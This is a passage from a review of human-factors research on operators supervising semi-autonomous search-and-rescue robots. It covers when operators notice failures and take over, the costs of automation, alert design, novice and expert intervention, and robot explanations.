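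Novices were also at least as confident in their interventions as experienced users. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediates 4.2, although eight of the 27 people gave no rating. Asking crew members how confident they feel would therefore not be a safe way to choose who directs the robots.

Most participants wanted the robot to signal when it needed help so that they didn't have to notice for themselves, and novices felt this most strongly. One of the Brisbane operators similarly wanted the system to alert him to motor faults, because he could discover them only when he got round to checking a robot and saw that it had not moved. But an alert would not have helped in the third tunnel, where the robot was driving normally and its software had detected nothing wrong.

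## Experiments on when operators step in

An operator who lets a robot drive itself has to notice when something is wrong, understand the problem and take over in time. Few people noticed the problem in the third of CSIRO's simulated tunnels. Software that hands control back by itself, as the Birmingham system could, helps the operator notice a problem, but the operator still has to understand it and take over in time.

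### What more automation costs when it fails

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more stages of a job or more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell each time.

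| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked but worse when they suddenly had to do the job themselves. The effect on workload is the least certain. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, four found no difference and two found an increase.

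Six experiments compared automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also chooses what to do. For example, a rescue robot that marks steep slopes on a map provides information, while one that picks a route around them also makes a choice. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, although only some of the six tested a breakdown. An operator who still makes some of the choices may therefore be better prepared to take over.

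A newer test of this pattern, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the more automated version did not catch significantly fewer of these six, but they took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones they caught.

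A robot moving at half a metre a second would travel 6 metres in those 12 seconds, though someone watching a robot's camera might lose more or less time than a student watching a radar screen. Students in both groups were also less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload was higher than usual for them. If this applies to rescue, operators are most likely to miss a robot's failure when they are busiest.

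Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data of this kind can predict performance in complex systems. Rescue work is more complex than most of these tasks, and nearly all the participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students. But *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue* found something similar with a simulated rescue robot. When the task was complex, people let the robot find more targets and missed more of its errors. Some noticed too few errors to tell a reliable robot from a less reliable one.

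Making the robot more reliable does not solve this problem. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on how machines show people what they are doing, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and be able to step in effectively.

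### Noticing a problem and understanding it

Operators can be slow to step in because they have not seen a warning, or because they are looking at the robot but do not realise it needs help. In *HRI-SA*, Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026) timed both kinds of delay while 30 people supervised simulated CSIRO robots searching a tunnel and a cave.

The robots needed the operator to drive them under low roofs and through narrow passages, and they sometimes took a wrong turn at a junction. They also sent pictures of possible casualties for the operator to check. The researchers measured the delay in noticing from when a picture joined the list until the operator started to check it. They measured the delay in understanding from when a robot began to perform badly until the operator stopped it or started to drive it, or until it moved on without help.

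Participants had instructions to check pictures as soon as possible, and within a minute at most. The researchers looked at the list every five seconds and found that in 16% of these checks, a picture had already been waiting for at least 30 seconds. They then trained software to recognise these long waits as they happened, using the number of waiting pictures, the operator's eye movements or both. In tests on people whose data it had not trained on, the best version for each kind of information did as follows:

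| Information used | Long waits detected | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting pictures | 74% | 67% |
| Eye movements | 89% | 57% |
| Both | 92% | 73% |

Several simpler models that used only the waiting pictures detected every long wait, but just 42% of their detections were correct. An interface that sounds an alert whenever something is waiting has a similar fault, because it interrupts operators who are already about to deal with it. Two participants said robot interfaces send so many alerts of this kind that operators become frustrated and overlook the critical ones. An interface with eye tracking could hold back an alert while the operator is looking in the right place.

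Senaratne and colleagues have so far used eye movements only to detect whether operators notice pictures on a list. It is harder to detect whether an operator understands that a robot has taken a wrong turn, since the operator may be looking at the robot the whole time. They also sent no alerts during the missions, so they have not yet tested whether well-timed alerts would make operators faster.

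### Alerts about the robot's surroundings

*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts using a real wheeled robot at an outdoor mock disaster site. The robot followed a planned route by itself, and the operator could take over with a joystick at any time. Each operator had five minutes to find victims and get the robot to the finish while solving a continuous series of shape puzzles.

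On one of the two runs, the screen showed three scores between 0 and 1. One rose when the robot detected personal belongings, a sign that people had been there. Another showed the radiation level, and the third showed how much noise was disturbing the laser the robot used to navigate. A warning sounded whenever a score went up. On the other run, the operator had the camera picture, the map and the plain radiation reading. The order of the runs varied, and the researchers changed the layout between them.

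The researchers recruited 16 people and analysed results from 14. With the scores on screen, participants switched the level of autonomy sooner when the situation changed (p = 0.040), reported less workload on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.007) and had more trust in their awareness of the situation (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims or solve the puzzles better. There were only two victims to find, so there was little room for improvement in the number found.

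Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, because they regarded the study as exploratory. None of the three differences would remain significant after the usual strict correction, although the one in workload comes close. It is also hard to attribute the faster switching to the scores themselves, because a sound alerted people when something had changed, and their training had recommended switching to teleoperation when that happened. A plain beep at the same moments might have worked as well.

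The researchers report in their summary that the scores encouraged people with higher trust in the system to use teleoperation more. People who trust a robot would normally let it drive, but this system included warnings as well as autonomous driving. People who believed a warning about belongings nearby had a reason to leave the planned route and look, which they could do only by teleoperation.

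The paper's detailed discussion describes a different pattern. With the scores on screen, people with low trust mostly drove by hand, while those with high trust split their time about equally between driving by hand and letting the robot drive. Without the scores, people with low trust mostly let the robot drive. Ruan and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the autonomous driving preferred to drive by hand, but felt able to only when they knew enough about the surroundings.

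In both accounts, better information about the surroundings made people more willing to take manual control. Neither shows a reliable link between trust and teleoperation. The scores did not significantly change how much people drove by hand overall (p = 0.17). The researchers had also excluded a woman who never used the autonomous mode, solely because she had "zero trust in any robot system", and this removed a clear example of low trust leading to teleoperation.

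### When novices and experts intervene

People with the same information can still act on it at different times. In the four simulated tunnels, Jiang and colleagues also recorded how soon people sent the robot a waypoint. They compared this with a reference time for each tunnel, set at ten seconds after the robot got stuck at a failure the researchers had planned.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to visible signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or was returning to an area it had already covered. Experienced users gave the robot more time to recover and intervened when its search became inefficient. Even so, one of them thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered if they had waited a little longer. A participant with intermediate experience gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds because they had seen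 it sometimes free itself in that time.

People in the experiment had a reason to wait, because they could intervene only once and doing so ended their part of the run. An operator who can send as many waypoints as they like loses less by acting early. Waiting is also a bad choice when a robot is sliding towards a drop. Experienced users probably did better because they could more reliably tell a pause from a failure, and because they pointed the robot away from the trouble when they did step in.

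Jiang and colleagues propose that robots estimate their operator's expertise from such behaviour, then give novices more guidance and interrupt experts less. Timing alone would be unreliable, because an expert who spots a problem before anyone else would look like a novice. The robot would also have to keep revising its estimate, because operators change with practice, as the Birmingham training experiment showed. One novice in the tunnels had already started intervening to improve efficiency by the second run.

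A simpler design would give novices some of what the experts already knew. The screen could show when the robot is trying to free itself and how long this usually takes. Novices would then have a reason to wait, and experts could ignore the message.

### Two simulations of a robot team-mate

Some researchers go further and want the robot to act as a teammate, sharing its plans and findings without being asked. The results of two rescue simulations seem to conflict on whether this helps.

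For *Revealing unexpected effects of rescue robots' team-membership in a virtual environment*, a study within the NIFTi project, Horsch, Smets and colleagues (2013) put 76 people into 38 pairs. In each pair, one person operated a ground robot and the other a flying one in a wrecked virtual office. They had up to 22 minutes to find six victims and map the area. One group of pairs used the robots as plain tools, with a paper map and walkie-talkies. A second group had an interactive map that showed where both robots were. A third had the interactive map and robots that offered advice, which a researcher secretly supplied.

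Pairs with the plain tools tended to find three victims sooner than those with the interactive map (p = 0.056). The two groups did not differ on a broader score that included the area searched and the difficulty of the victims found. Horsch and colleagues suggest that the team-mate robots raised mental workload, because adding a victim to the interactive map took more steps than marking a paper one. They did not measure workload, but recommend doing so in future.

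Pairs also shared less information by voice when they had the interactive map. The plain-tool group averaged 37 such messages, the group with the map 32, and the group with the map and advice 20. The researchers think people may have stopped mentioning things their partner could in principle see on the map.

This experiment mostly compared a paper map with an electronic one, and probably did not test a robot team-mate. Participants rated the robots as most team-like when they showed their positions but gave no advice. When asked about the robots' good and bad points, participants made only one comment about the robots' speech.

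Bartlett (2015), in *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue*, found the opposite with 20 pairs in the video game *Minecraft*. One person in each pair played the robot and searched a damaged building. The other, the operator, sat behind a divider, could not see the game and marked on a map what their partner described. With the "remote" robot, the operator had the only map, planned the search and gave every instruction. With the "intelligent" robot, the person playing the robot also had a map, planned the search and could act without orders.

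| Average | Remote robot | Intelligent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 38) | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Operator's workload (NASA-TLX, converted to 0–100) | 49 | 29 |
| Rooms the operator marked correctly (out of 18) | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Words spoken by the operator | 938 | 231 |

The fall in workload is the strongest result. The difference in team scores was significant (p = 0.020) only after adjusting for the pairs' spatial ability and employment. The unadjusted averages and their spread give a p-value of about 0.18. The thesis also reports better awareness with the intelligent robot, based on the rooms marked correctly, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.30). More operators in that group had numbered the rooms on their maps, which may have helped them keep track.

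The two designs changed the operator's job differently. Horsch and colleagues' participants still operated a robot in every condition, and in the team-mate versions they also had a map to update and sometimes advice to listen to. In Bartlett's experiment, the intelligent robot took over planning and step-by-step directions, which had been especially laborious for an operator who could not see. A person supplied the robot's intelligence, so it understood loose instructions and recognised what it was looking at. A real robot would leave more of that work to the operator.

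In both experiments, people talked less when the robot acted more like a team-mate. This saved Bartlett's operators effort, because they no longer had to dictate every move. In the NIFTi experiment, it may have left the pairs without information they needed. A drop in communication alone is therefore poor evidence that a team is working well.

### What to tell an operator who has to take over

A replay can show an operator how a robot got into trouble. Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues (2006), in *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy*, replayed recent video to people supervising a team of construction robots. People understood the situation fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of video from one camera, and most accurately after 10 seconds from three. A robot could offer all three views when it can wait safely on a landing, but one view is better if it is slipping and the operator has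 to respond quickly.

Operators most need to know why the robot did something when the robot departs from the plan. In Bartlett's experiment, pairs that talked proportionally more about places where the building did not match the map scored higher (r = 0.64). These pairs may have explored more and found more mismatches, so the correlation does not show that the explanations helped.

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tested explanations more directly. The lead author is Erin Chiou of Arizona State University, not Manolis Chiou of the Birmingham experiments. Sixty people watched a robot's video and marked victims and damage on a map while a researcher, playing the robot, sent them text messages. The robot explained every departure from its route to one group and none to another. For the other two groups, it explained only if asked, and one of these groups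 had practised asking it questions.

The groups did not differ significantly in how many victims they identified or, overall, in how accurately they marked damage. In one pairwise comparison, people who always got explanations marked damage more accurately than those who had practised asking for them (p = 0.020), but this is weak evidence. Waiting for questions also has a practical problem, because most people in an earlier pilot test never asked any. Asking takes effort, since the operator has to realise what is missing, phrase the question, send it and watch for the reply.

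Even the robot that always explained had only eight planned departures to explain in a 20-minute mission, so the experiment provides little evidence about a robot that comments constantly. Longer explanations may also please operators without helping them. In *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, people found explanatory feedback clearer than brief messages and thought the robot more competent, but they performed no better and their workload did not fall.

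There is the least evidence about the effect of telling operators how confident the robot is. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices ignored the confidence levels that a robot reported. The laser-noise score in Ruan and colleagues' experiment was more usable, because it warned of a specific failure and people knew what to do about it. But the researchers tested it only together with the other two scores, so its own effect is unknown.

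How much the operator needs to know also changes during a mission. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) proposes that an operator needs very little information when the ground is easy or the robot is capable, and much more when either changes. On that view, constant updates while the robot crosses a flat floor only add to the operator's reading. The most useful message would appear when the robot stalls or leaves its plan, and would include the cause and a short replay. The operator would see a confidence score only when it was low enough to require action.

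In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, the alert itself delayed some people, who waited for the three-second warning sound to finish before they switched to the joystick. The researchers suggest a short vibration of the joystick instead, much like the one the Idaho engineers used to signal a blocked path.
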